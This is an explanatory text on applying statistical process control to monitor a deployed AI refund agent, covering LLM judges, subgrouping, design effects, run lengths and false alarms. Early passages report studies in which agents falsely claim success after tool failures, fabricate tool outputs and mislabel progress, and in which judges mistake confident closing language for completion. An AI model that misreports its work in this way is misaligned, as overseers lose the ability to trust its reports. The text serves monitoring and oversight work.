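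Small changes to an agent's instructions can also change its reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks in which a tool had failed. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses under ordinary instructions, 9.3% when told to be transparent, and 0.8% under a structured set of rules about evidence. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value that their tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut that rate roughly tenfold and left a marker that a simple text search can find. The retailer should probably make such a change, but it would then need a new baseline, because admitted failures could rise even if the agent failed no more often.

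Progress reports have similar problems. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to label each message to a customer with the stage the task had reached. Partway through telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right label only 5.8–11.5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint once the researchers had removed a formatting wrapper. After the task was complete, it was right at only 48.1% of checkpoints, and its wrong labels named an earlier stage. If the retailer charted the number of refunds labelled "in progress", switching models could set off an alarm even if the work hadn't changed.

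A more useful variable is the number of an agent's claims that do not match the records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks claims against the record of what the agent's tools did. The retailer could count messages that announce a refund missing from the payment ledger. Software can do this for all 50,000 tasks, but it will miss refunds the agent paid to people who were not entitled to them.

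### The judge as a measuring instrument

Deciding whether a customer was entitled to a refund takes judgement, so the retailer might give that work to a judge, a language model that grades each trajectory. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of erroneous tasks that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of correct tasks that it passes. If the true error rate is p, the judge will flag:

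observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose the retailer has met its specification of 1% errors, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The judge will flag 5.75% of tasks, and 86% of those flags will be on correct work. If true errors double to 2%, the flagged rate rises to only 6.5%. If errors stay at 1% but specificity falls to 94%, the flagged rate rises to 6.7%. With 50,000 graded tasks, the upper control limit is about 6.1%, so the chart raises an alarm in both cases, and people reading it cannot tell whether the agent has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

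The judge's specificity matters a lot because nearly all tasks are correct. It can fall when the supplier updates the judge or when the agent changes its style. For example, if the agent stops explaining how it verified a customer, an unchanged judge may start flagging correct refunds.

Factories use measurement system analysis to test the instrument separately from the product. The simplest test is to measure the same thing twice. When Chen and colleagues put the same opinion questions to GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. These figures gave them a baseline for the 27% of answers that differed between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises this and several other drift studies for not stating their measurement resolution, the smallest change they could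 detect.

The retailer can also keep a reference set of trajectories that auditors have already checked, and have the judge regrade it every week. With 2,000 correct tasks in the set, the standard error of the estimated specificity is about half a percentage point. Regrading would reveal most large changes in the judge. It would not reveal whether the judge misgrades the agent's new style, because the reference set contains only the old style. Auditors must keep checking recent tasks to detect that.

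Recent evidence suggests that retailers should not assume a sensitivity of 80%. Advani tested how well five judges with five prompts could tell false successes from real ones, using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. Giving that judge the full specification of the correct outcome did not improve its score. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the task was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training.

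An AUROC of 0.64 is very low for monitoring. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a judge with 95% specificity would catch only about 13% of false successes. If false successes then doubled from 1% to 2% of tasks, the share of tasks flagged would rise by 0.08 percentage points, which is less than one standard error even with 50,000 tasks.

Differences between the test samples weaken the paper's most striking comparison. When each method flags 10% of trajectories for review, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test trajectories and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging a tenth of its sample. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between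 the judge's 0.64 and the classifier's 0.83 is better evidence that the classifier performs better.

Half of the classifier's flags at that setting were false, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks without retraining. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. The retailer would have to measure its own judge on its own tasks.

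### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Much of the research on monitoring machine learning looks for any shift in the data, such as customers asking about different products. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore a shift unless it makes the model perform meaningfully worse. The operator chooses a loss, such as one for an error and zero for a correct task, and a tolerance ε. The method then works as follows:

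1. Estimate the error rate in the baseline and calculate an upper confidence bound, U.
2. As checked results arrive, calculate a lower confidence bound, L, on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

The monitor raises an alarm only when the error rate has almost certainly risen by more than the tolerance. For the refund agent, a baseline of 4% and a tolerance of 0.9 points would give the 4.9% boundary from the previous section. The bounds do not assume normally distributed data. They also remain valid however often someone checks them, which matters when setting alarm rules.

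Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits. They blurred some test images, drew zigzags over others and displaced others. They set the tolerance at an increase of ten percentage points in errors. Displacement looks like the mildest of these changes to a person, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did enough harm to matter. A monitor that measured how different the images looked could easily have flagged the wrong changes.

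The same reasoning applies to embedding distance, which is a poor basis for urgent alerts. In December, the refund agent's messages may move far from the baseline because customers are returning presents, while its error rate stays the same. After an alarm, the distance can still help an investigator work out what changed. It can also help auditors choose which unfamiliar requests to read.

### Correcting a judge with a few audits

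Tracking harm directly requires verified results, and the retailer has only 500 a day. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with a large number of machine labels. In the retailer's terms, the estimated error rate is:

η × J(unaudited) + A − η × J(audited)

J is the share of tasks that the judge flags, A is the share of audited tasks in which the auditors find an error, and η is the weight given to the judge. Suppose η is 0.4 and the judge normally flags 8% of tasks. One day, the auditors find errors in 4.8% of their sample, and the judge flags 10% of that sample but 8% of the other tasks. The audited tasks are probably unusually difficult. The estimated error rate is 0.4 × 8% + 4.8% − 0.4 × 10% = 4.0%.

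If the judge becomes stricter, it flags more tasks in both groups. The two increases cancel out on average, so the estimate stays correct even when the judge is bad. This requires the auditors to choose their tasks at random.

A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and true errors at 4%, giving the judge full weight (η = 1) would increase the standard error from 0.88 points to 1.04. The best weight, about 0.39, would reduce the standard error to 0.74, making 500 audits as precise as roughly 700 without the judge. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the same 500 audits would be as precise as almost 1,700. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the weight, based on how closely the errors the judge flags match the true ones, and re-estimate it from recent data as monitoring continues.

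Machine labels sped up detection only modestly in their language model test. They monitored a small model that answered questions, and switched to harder questions at step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. With one true label per step, the earlier method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 machine labels per step moved the alarm to about step 500. With adaptive weights, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

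Both methods can be slow because they track the average since monitoring began. A tutorial for the software package glide, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, simulates an assistant with 100 judged conversations a week, 20 of which people also review. The assistant's hallucination rate starts at 28%, and the alarm threshold is 30%. The true rate passes 30% in week 18, but the alarm comes in week 38, when the rate has reached about 55%. Low rates in the early weeks hold the average down, so it does not pass 30% until week 25.

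The retailer could instead calculate a corrected error rate for each day and plot it on a CUSUM chart, which does not let a long run of good days offset later bad ones. The retailer would then lose the stronger guarantee against false alarms, and would have to calculate the chart's limits from the day-to-day spread of the corrected rates.

### Late and expensive outcomes

Charting outcomes can reveal problems late, because a customer may take a month to dispute a refund. If the agent's error rate rises from 4% to 8%, it will make 2,000 extra errors a day, which at an average of $4 each would cost the retailer $240,000 over that month. Disputes also leave out most overpayments, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

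This is a good reason not to wait for disputes, but an auditor can check the returns policy and the payment ledger on the same day. If each audit costs $3, 500 audits a day cost $1,500, while the doubled error rate costs $8,000 a day. The original p-chart would detect this doubling on the first day about six times in seven. If an agent's work is low-stakes or easily reversed, the retailer might reasonably audit far fewer tasks and accept slower detection.

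Late outcomes are still useful for checking the faster measures. When disputes arrive, the retailer can look up how the judge and the auditors marked the same tasks. If both passed many of the disputed refunds, the marking standard needs to change. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can also accept true labels that arrive in delayed batches, though it cannot raise an alarm about errors nobody has discovered yet.

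Even a same-day audit may be too late for rare and serious harms. The separate chart of payments to unverified customers helps because software can count skipped identity checks in every task before anyone knows which ones led to fraud.

The retailer can test such a variable before relying on it. Engineers could set up a copy of the agent to handle simulated requests, then disable its identity check, give it an outdated returns policy or make its payment tool fail silently, and see which variables change. They should also check which variables stay steady after harmless changes, such as rewording the greeting or switching to faster servers. A variable that reacts to the new greeting but misses the failed payments should not be used to page on-call staff.

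## Grouping observations so that real changes show

Most points on the refund agent's charts so far have combined a whole day's tasks. The retailer could instead combine the tasks from one hour, one product line or one version of the model. The grouping determines what counts as ordinary variation, and so affects which changes show up on the chart.

A rational subgroup is a set of observations chosen so that a special cause shows up as differences between subgroups, not within them. Wheeler (2015) advises taking each subgroup from a small region of time, space or product, so that conditions within it are nearly uniform.

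### How grouping sets the limits

For a measured quantity such as handling time, a chart of group averages takes its limits from the spread inside the groups:

limits = overall average ± 3 × s / √n

Here s is the typical standard deviation within a group, and n is the number of observations in each group. Differences between groups do not enter the formula, so the chart raises an alarm when the groups differ by more than the variation within them can explain.

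A special cause that acts within every group makes s larger. Suppose handling times normally have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, but half of each day's tasks go through a faulty server that adds 30 seconds. The standard deviation within each day rises to 18 seconds, so the limits become 1.8 times as wide. The fault doesn't show up as a difference between days because it affects every day equally, but grouping by server would expose it. JMP's *Understanding Control Charts and Concepts of Variation* gives a factory equivalent, a group of parts made in the same fixture by one operator on one machine.

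Groups can also be too uniform. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that a sample of more than one observation is not automatically a rational subgroup. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping*, a guide based on healthcare charts, simulates someone who steps on the scales three times each morning. The three readings barely differ, so the limits are only about 0.2 kg either side of the average. But the person's weight varies by around half a kilogram from day to day, so most mornings would trigger an alarm. The guide recommends plotting daily averages and calculating the limits from the variation between days.

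The retailer would make the same mistake if it chose a new test request each morning and gave it to its agent five times. The spread within each set of five would reflect only the randomness of the model's output, so any unusually slow request would look like a fault.

A p-chart calculates the spread within a group from the average error rate and the group size, instead of measuring it. Mixing unlike tasks therefore doesn't widen the chart's limits much, but it can dilute a change too much for it to be visible.

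### Large refunds among small ones

Suppose 20 of the agent's 50,000 daily tasks are refunds of about $2,000 each, and the agent normally gets 0.5% of them wrong. After a model update, it gets 5% wrong. This adds 0.9 errors a day, costing about $1,800. The daily error total normally has a standard deviation of about 44, so the overall chart will almost certainly not show the change, even if software grades every task perfectly. The random audit of 500 tasks a day includes one of these refunds on fewer than one day in five.

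If the retailer charts only the large refunds and sets the alarm at two errors in a day, it catches the change in about four days on average. The chart raises a false alarm about once every 220 days. Auditing all 20 refunds costs $60 a day at the $3 per audit assumed earlier.

An overall chart can also mislead when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose that 80% of requests are simple, with a 2% error rate, and 20% are complex, with a 12% error rate. The overall rate is 4%. If complex requests grow to 30% of the total, the overall rate rises to 5%, although the agent handles each kind as well as before. If complex requests instead shrink to 15% of the total and their error rate rises to 15%, the overall rate is 3.95%, and the chart doesn't show that the agent has become worse at them.

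Separate charts for simple and complex requests would lead to the right conclusion in both cases. A retailer that wants a single chart can weight the two error rates by each type's usual share of requests, 80% and 20%, whatever the day's actual mix. The weighted rate stays at 4% in the first case and rises to 4.6% in the second.

### Steps that go wrong together

Suppose the retailer grades steps instead of whole tasks. Each day it draws 50 trajectories, grades ten steps in each, and normally finds 4% of the steps wrong. The p-chart formula treats these as 500 independent observations and gives limits of 1.4% and 6.6%. But an agent that misreads the returns policy at one step is likely to make related errors at the next few.

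The design effect measures how much this kind of clustering multiplies the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and gives a formula for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. With ten steps per trajectory and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.9 times the calculated one, and the limits are only 1.56 true standard deviations from the average. The chart will raise an alarm on about 12% of normal days instead of 0.3%. The 500 steps carry as much information as 135 independent ones.

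Errors in real trajectories cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step labels of agents' work. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. If each step depended only on the one before, runs of the average length in these data would have design effects of about 2.1 and 3.1. A three-sigma chart that treated steps as independent would then raise false alarms on roughly 4% and 9% of normal days. Differences in difficulty between tasks could raise these rates.

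The correlation can change when the model does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not. A retailer that changes models should estimate the correlation again.

Tests that reuse prompts or source material have the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) ran an agent ten times on each fact, and a correlation of only 0.077 raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard errors on three public benchmarks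 by 1.1 to 3.05.

Clustering also makes a clean result less reassuring. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that safety tests often generate many prompts from a few templates. If a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, a test of 500 independent prompts will find no harmful output only 0.7% of the time. If the 500 prompts come from 50 templates, and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the test will find none 61% of the time.

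The correlation has to be measured on the same quantity that the chart tracks. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, sampled whole documents containing about 1,000 sentences in total and used the sentences' scores to set cutoffs. The sentences gave as much information as 217 independent ones for a cutoff at the median, but as much as 621 for one at the 95th percentile. So if the retailer charts the share of tasks that exceed a token limit, it needs to know how often related tasks exceed that limit together. Using the correlation between their token counts instead could give the wrong effective sample size.

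The simplest remedy is to plot one result per trajectory, such as whether it contains any error. If the retailer needs a chart of steps, it can grade one step from each of 500 trajectories, though the auditors will have to read more context. Or it can keep the 50 trajectories and multiply the calculated standard deviation by the square root of the design effect.

This last correction needs a baseline with a stable error rate. If the baseline covers two model versions with different error rates, the gap between those rates will inflate the estimated correlation and widen the limits. In *Who Gets Named*, the design effect for one comparison was 3.83 when calculated within each of two sets of prompts, and 5.35 when calculated across both.

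### When ordinary days differ

Tasks from the same day also form a cluster, because they share promotions, delivery problems and a mix of customers. If the underlying error rate varies from day to day for ordinary reasons, daily error counts vary more than they would under a binomial distribution, which statisticians call overdispersion.

SAS's *Determining the Components of Variation* gives the example of film manufacturing, where temperature, pressure and raw material change between groups. It splits the variation into two components, one between groups and one within them. The variance of a group's average is then:

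σ²(between) + σ²(within) / n

Taking more observations per group shrinks only the second term. Suppose the refund agent's true error rate varies between ordinary days with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 500 audits, sampling error is 0.88 points, and the day-to-day variation raises the false alarm rate only from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Grading all 50,000 tasks cuts sampling error to 0.088 points, and the binomial limits then trigger a false alarm on about 40% of ordinary days. A correlation of just 0.0002 between tasks on the same day is enough to produce that false alarm rate.

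*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of figures from emergency departments, with about 280,000 attendances a week. On average, 4.7% of patients were not seen within four hours. The binomial limits for these data are roughly 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, although special causes are very unlikely to have affected that many weeks.

David Laney, a quality engineer, proposed an adjusted p-chart in 2002 to deal with this. JMP describes the calculation, which for daily data works as follows:

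1. Express each day's proportion as a number of binomial standard errors above or below the average.
2. Find the average absolute difference between consecutive days, and divide it by 1.128 to convert it into a standard deviation. Call this σz.
3. Multiply the distance from the centre line to the ordinary limits by σz.

If the data are binomial, σz should be close to 1 and the chart matches an ordinary p-chart. For the emergency departments, σz is 10.6, so the limits widen to about 3.4% and 6.0%, and no week falls outside them. For the refund agent with every task graded, σz would be about 3.6 and the limits would be about 3.1% and 4.9%.

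Laney's method treats any difference between baseline days as ordinary. If the payment service failed every few days during the baseline, those failures would widen the limits and the chart would flag fewer of them. A few severe failures can greatly affect estimates of spread. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes this point about run-to-run variation in agents' scores, where squaring the deviations gives rare disasters weight far out of proportion to their frequency. Analysts should therefore look for the causes of the spread before adjusting for it. If Mondays account for most of it, comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays gives narrower limits than Laney's chart.

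### Repeated runs of the same test

Binomial limits can also be too wide. Suppose the retailer runs its agent on the same 500 simulated requests every night. The difficulty of the requests does not change, so the scores vary only because the agent behaves inconsistently.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of several coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, whereas the binomial formula gives 2.1 points. A p-chart uses the binomial figure, so its limits for this agent would be more than six points either side of the average, and it would almost always miss a four-point drop. Limits based on the actual spread would be three points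 either side and would catch the drop about five times in six. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the retailer would want a longer baseline.

The more consistent the agent is, the narrower the limits should be. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations (ρ) between 0.30 and 0.77 for repeated attempts at the same questions in GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. On a fixed set of tasks, the variance between runs is about 1 − ρ times the binomial variance. The limits should therefore be about 84% of the binomial width when ρ is 0.30, and 48% when it is 0.77.

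Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed budget, running more tasks with fewer repeats of each gives a better estimate of an agent's general ability. The two designs are about equally precise for comparing one night with the next on a fixed set of tasks, but the larger set covers more ways to fail.

### Candidate groupings for an agent

The table gives the retailer's main options. A grouping can hide a special cause by spreading its effects thinly across every group.

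| Group by | Special cause it could reveal | Special cause it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Someone deletes one brand's returns policy | Errors rise only on large refunds, which are a few of each type |
| Stakes | The agent becomes careless with large refunds | One product line's prices are out of date |
| Model version | An update makes the agent worse | A tool that both versions use starts returning stale data |
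| Customer | One person repeats a trick that skips the identity check | Many people use the same trick once each |
| Prompt template | An engineer's edit breaks one set of instructions | The supplier changes the model behind every template |
| Time | The payment service fails for an hour | A few errors occur in every hour, all from one server |

Groups work best when they match the way a fault would spread through the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of failed runs in which people had labelled the agent responsible for each failure. In 26 of 58 runs by one team of agents, the model supplier's content filter had shut down the agent coordinating the work, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Most of the labels blamed a different agent. Charting failures separately for each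 blamed agent would have split up failures with the same cause, while a single count of supplier errors would have kept them together.

Model versions are easiest to compare when the operator assigns tasks to them at random. If the operator tries a new version on simple requests first, that version will look better because its work is easier. Complex tasks may also need their own charts because their scores can vary more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, this variation was greatest on complex tasks that involved several applications.

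*The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping* recommends collecting data at least as often as the changes to be detected occur. Its chart of monthly hospital infections shows one extreme value and a lasting shift. Both disappear when the same data are combined into two-month periods.

The same problem arises if a payment failure makes half of the agent's tasks fail for an hour. The daily audit of 500 tasks would find about 30 errors instead of the usual 20, but an alarm requires 34. If the auditors spread their work evenly over the day, they would read about 21 tasks from each hour and find about 11 errors in the bad one. An alarm set at six errors in an hour would almost certainly catch the failure, and would go off falsely about once a year.

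Longer periods are better for detecting small, lasting changes. If the retailer charted its large refunds weekly, with an alarm at three errors, it would have about as many false alarms as with the daily chart. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 2% at the start of a week, the weekly chart would take about 13 days on average to detect it and the daily chart about 17. But the daily chart detects the rise to 5% faster, because the weekly chart cannot raise an alarm until the week ends.

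### Small groups and extra charts

Finer grouping can leave too little data in each group. If the retailer grouped its 500 audits by ten task types, three refund sizes, two model versions and 24 hours of the day, it would have 1,440 groups. It would also have 1,440 charts, each adding false alarms.

The retailer can keep the overall chart and add others only where errors are unusually costly or where a fault could plausibly affect one group alone. It should still record the task type, model version, template, server and time of every task so that an investigator can split the data after an alarm, which would be impossible if it kept only daily totals.

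The retailer can also choose how many audits each group gets. Reading all 20 large refunds adds only 4% to the auditors' work. If it does this, it must weight the results by each group's share of tasks when it calculates the overall error rate, because large refunds will be overrepresented in the audits.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For small groups, the retailer can instead calculate the exact binomial probability of each error count, which is how the figures for the daily alarm at two errors were calculated. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping* suggests at least five events per group for counts, but the large refunds normally produce only one error every ten days. The daily chart can still catch a large increase, but it cannot show an improvement because most days already have zero errors.

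The chart is also slow to detect modest increases. If the error rate on large refunds doubled from 0.5% to 1%, it would take about two months on average to raise an alarm, and the extra errors would cost around $12,000 in that time. Since the auditors already read all 20 refunds, the retailer would do better to have them approve each one before the agent pays it. The chart could then track how often they reject the agent's decisions.

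## False alarm rates and detection delay

Splitting the refund agent's tasks by type, value and model version makes some faults easier to see, but it also gives the retailer more charts, and each chart occasionally raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Wider control limits make these false alarms rarer, but the retailer then learns about real changes later.

### The average run length

The average run length (ARL) between false alarms follows from the false alarm rate, α. Let A be the average number of checks up to and including the first false alarm. The first check always takes place. With probability 1 − α it raises no alarm, and if the checks are independent, the wait starts afresh and lasts another A checks on average:

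A = 1 + (1 − α)A, so A = 1/α

With three-sigma limits and normally distributed data, a false alarm occurs on average once every 370 checks (1/0.0027). The refund agent's p-chart has an exact binomial false alarm rate of about 0.24%, or one false alarm every 14 months of daily audits.

However, false alarms arrive at irregular intervals. With an ARL of 370, the first has a one in ten chance of coming within 39 checks.

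The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that if results can depend on earlier ones in any way, the ARL is only guaranteed to be at least (1/α + 1)/2, which is about 186 checks for three-sigma limits. The full 1/α is guaranteed if the false alarm rate is at most α at every check, whatever the earlier results were.

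### Many checks, many false alarms

A three-sigma chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm at each check, so frequent checks produce frequent false alarms. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards body ASTM, gives the example of a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes, or 360 a day. Its chart averages nearly one false alarm a day, and the chance of a day with none is only about 38%. A factory that charts 40 measurements on each of nine daily batches also makes 360 checks a day, so it averages the same number of false alarms.

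Suppose the retailer runs 50 agents and charts six metrics for each daily. These 300 checks produce about 0.8 false alarms a day, or nearly 300 a year. If the metrics are independent, 56% of days will have at least one false alarm. In practice, an agent's token use and response time tend to rise together, so false alarms will come in clusters, but their average number stays the same.

### Extra rules and short baselines

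Many charts also use run rules, which raise an alarm at a suspicious pattern even if no single point is outside the limits. A 1956 Western Electric handbook made three of them standard. They raise an alarm if two of three successive points are more than two standard errors above the centre line, four of five are more than one standard error above it, or eight in a row are above it. The same rules apply below the line.

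Run rules detect small shifts sooner but raise more false alarms. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) calculates the exact effect using Markov chains, which track how close the recent points are to completing a pattern. With all three rules, the ARL falls from 370 to about 92. The retailer's 300 daily charts would then average 3.3 false alarms a day instead of 0.8.

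That rate is not always a burden. *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart* (Klein, 2000) mentions a factory that replaced the three rules with a simpler one and kept an ARL of about 92. Its engineers did not report the false alarms as troublesome. A team with a handful of charts can probably manage the extra rules more easily than one with hundreds.

A short baseline can also raise the false alarm rate without anyone noticing. Suppose the retailer calculates its limits from only ten days of audits. If the true error rate is 4%, the ten-day average has about a one in seven chance of being 3.7% or lower. At 3.7%, the upper limit falls to 6.2%, so 32 errors trigger an alarm instead of 34. The monitor then raises a false alarm every 143 days on average, compared with every 418 days for limits based on the true rate. If the estimate is too high, false alarms become rarer but real increases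 take longer to detect.

*On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reviews research on this problem. The standard advice for measured quantities is to collect 20 to 40 groups of about five observations. An influential 1993 paper recommended several hundred observations instead, but later work found that even with this many, the false alarm rates that different people got from the same procedure varied widely. Charts that monitor spread may need several thousand observations.

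Few companies will wait that long, so Does and colleagues recommend widening the limits to allow for the uncertainty. The analyst chooses a minimum ARL and a high probability of meeting it, such as 90%, then calculates the limits that achieve this. According to the studies they review, the wider limits slow the detection of real changes only slightly.

### The delay before an alarm

A chart that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms, so the retailer also needs to know each chart's out-of-control run length, the average number of checks it takes to detect a change of a given size. If each check misses the change with probability β, this average is 1/(1 − β).

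The table shows the trade-off. Klein gives the figures for three-sigma limits and for a rule that requires two successive points beyond 1.78 standard errors on the same side. The other figures use the same normal distribution.

| True shift, in standard errors | Limits at 2 | Limits at 3 | Limits at 4 | Two in a row beyond 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 22 | 370 | 15,800 | 370 |
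| 1 | 6.2 | 44 | 740 | 26 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 44 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

For the refund agent, a shift of two standard errors raises the error rate from 4% to about 5.75%. That is 875 extra errors a day, which cost $3,500 at $4 each. Limits set at three standard errors take about six days to detect the shift, at a cost of some $22,000. Limits at four standard errors would almost eliminate false alarms, but the average cost before detection would rise to about $150,000.

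Klein's two-in-a-row rule has the same ARL as the three-sigma chart and detects shifts of one or two standard errors sooner. It detects large shifts slightly later because it always needs two points. An EWMA chart with an ARL of 370 is faster still on the smaller shifts, taking 10 checks to detect a shift of one standard error and 3.5 to detect a shift of two.

Charts that accumulate evidence also make it much cheaper to have few false alarms. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the best achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. For a shift of μ standard errors in normally distributed data, and a long ARL, it is roughly:

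delay ≈ ln(ARL) / (μ²/2)

If the retailer raises the ARL from 370 to 15,800, a well-tuned CUSUM needs only seven or eight more checks to detect a shift of one standard error. The ordinary chart needs almost 700 more because it doesn't use data from earlier days. A retailer that gets too many alarms should consider switching to a CUSUM before widening its existing chart's limits.

Average delays can also mislead. The three-sigma chart takes 44 checks on average to detect a shift of one standard error, but one time in ten it takes more than 100. Zwetsloot and colleagues say the average run length is most useful when people stop the process after an alarm. When the process keeps running, they suggest other measures, such as the percentage of changes detected. For example, the three-sigma chart detects 70% of two-standard-error shifts within a week but only 15% of one-standard-error shifts.

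### When most alarms are false

Even if a monitor has a low false alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false when meaningful changes in behaviour are rare.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the refund agent's trajectories is seriously harmful, for example because it sends a customer's address to a stranger. A monitor checks all 50,000 trajectories each day and flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It therefore flags four of the day's five harmful trajectories, along with about 500 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, and if each takes ten minutes to review, the retailer needs 84 hours of staff time a day.

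*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook chapter on control charts, offers another way to do the calculation, using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an alarm when there is a problem divided by the probability of an alarm when there is none. The chapter repeats a rule of thumb from medicine that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence. This monitor's ratio is 80, but the odds of harm before the alarm were 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 80 raises them to only about 1 to 125.

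For half of its alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless trajectory in 12,500. Raising the score at which it flags a trajectory would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more harmful ones.

The same arithmetic affects control charts as a process improves. In *True And False Alarms in Quality Control*, Baudin (2024) imagines a factory that makes 1,000 parts a day and charts each one. At first, 100 parts a day trigger real alarms and 2.7 trigger false ones. Engineers remove the causes of the real alarms, which Baudin assumes fall by 30% each time the total number of parts made doubles. After a year, there are only five real alarms a day but still 2.7 false ones, so the ratio of real to false alarms has dropped from 37 to 1.85.

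The learning curve is assumed rather than based on factory data, but the direction of the effect does not depend on it. If the retailer's 300 charts detect 300 real changes in their first year, about half of the alarms are real. If better testing cuts the real changes to 30 a year, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Staff who have spent months investigating false alarms may then ignore a real one. Does and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms can lead people to disregard a chart altogether.

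One of Baudin's readers objected that charts kept by line workers had greatly improved several factories. Baudin looked up one case, a soldering process in Mexico, and found that the process had improved until it no longer needed the charts. This fits the argument, because charts are most useful while a process still has many faults to find. The retailer should therefore expect to widen its charts' limits, or check the charts less often, as its agents become more reliable.

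### Controlling false discoveries across many charts

Giving each chart a long ARL limits the number of false alarms but not their share of the total. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of alarms that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows for a day's results:

1. Convert each chart's result into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that unusual if nothing has changed.
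2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last position i in the list where the p-value is at most i × q/m. Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate.
4. Raise an alarm on every chart up to that position.

With 300 charts and q = 10%, a chart can raise an alarm on its own only if its p-value is 0.00033 or less. If the smallest p-value on a quiet day is 0.002, a three-sigma chart would raise an alarm but the procedure would not. On a day when a faulty tool affects many agents, 20 charts might have p-values below 0.005. The cutoff for the 20th smallest p-value is 0.0067, so all 20 charts raise alarms, including some that three-sigma limits would have missed.

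If the charts are independent and nothing has changed, the procedure raises an alarm on 10% of days, compared with 56% for three-sigma limits. However, it detects changes more slowly when only one chart has changed. A shift of three standard errors would take 3.6 days on average to detect, compared with two days for three-sigma limits.

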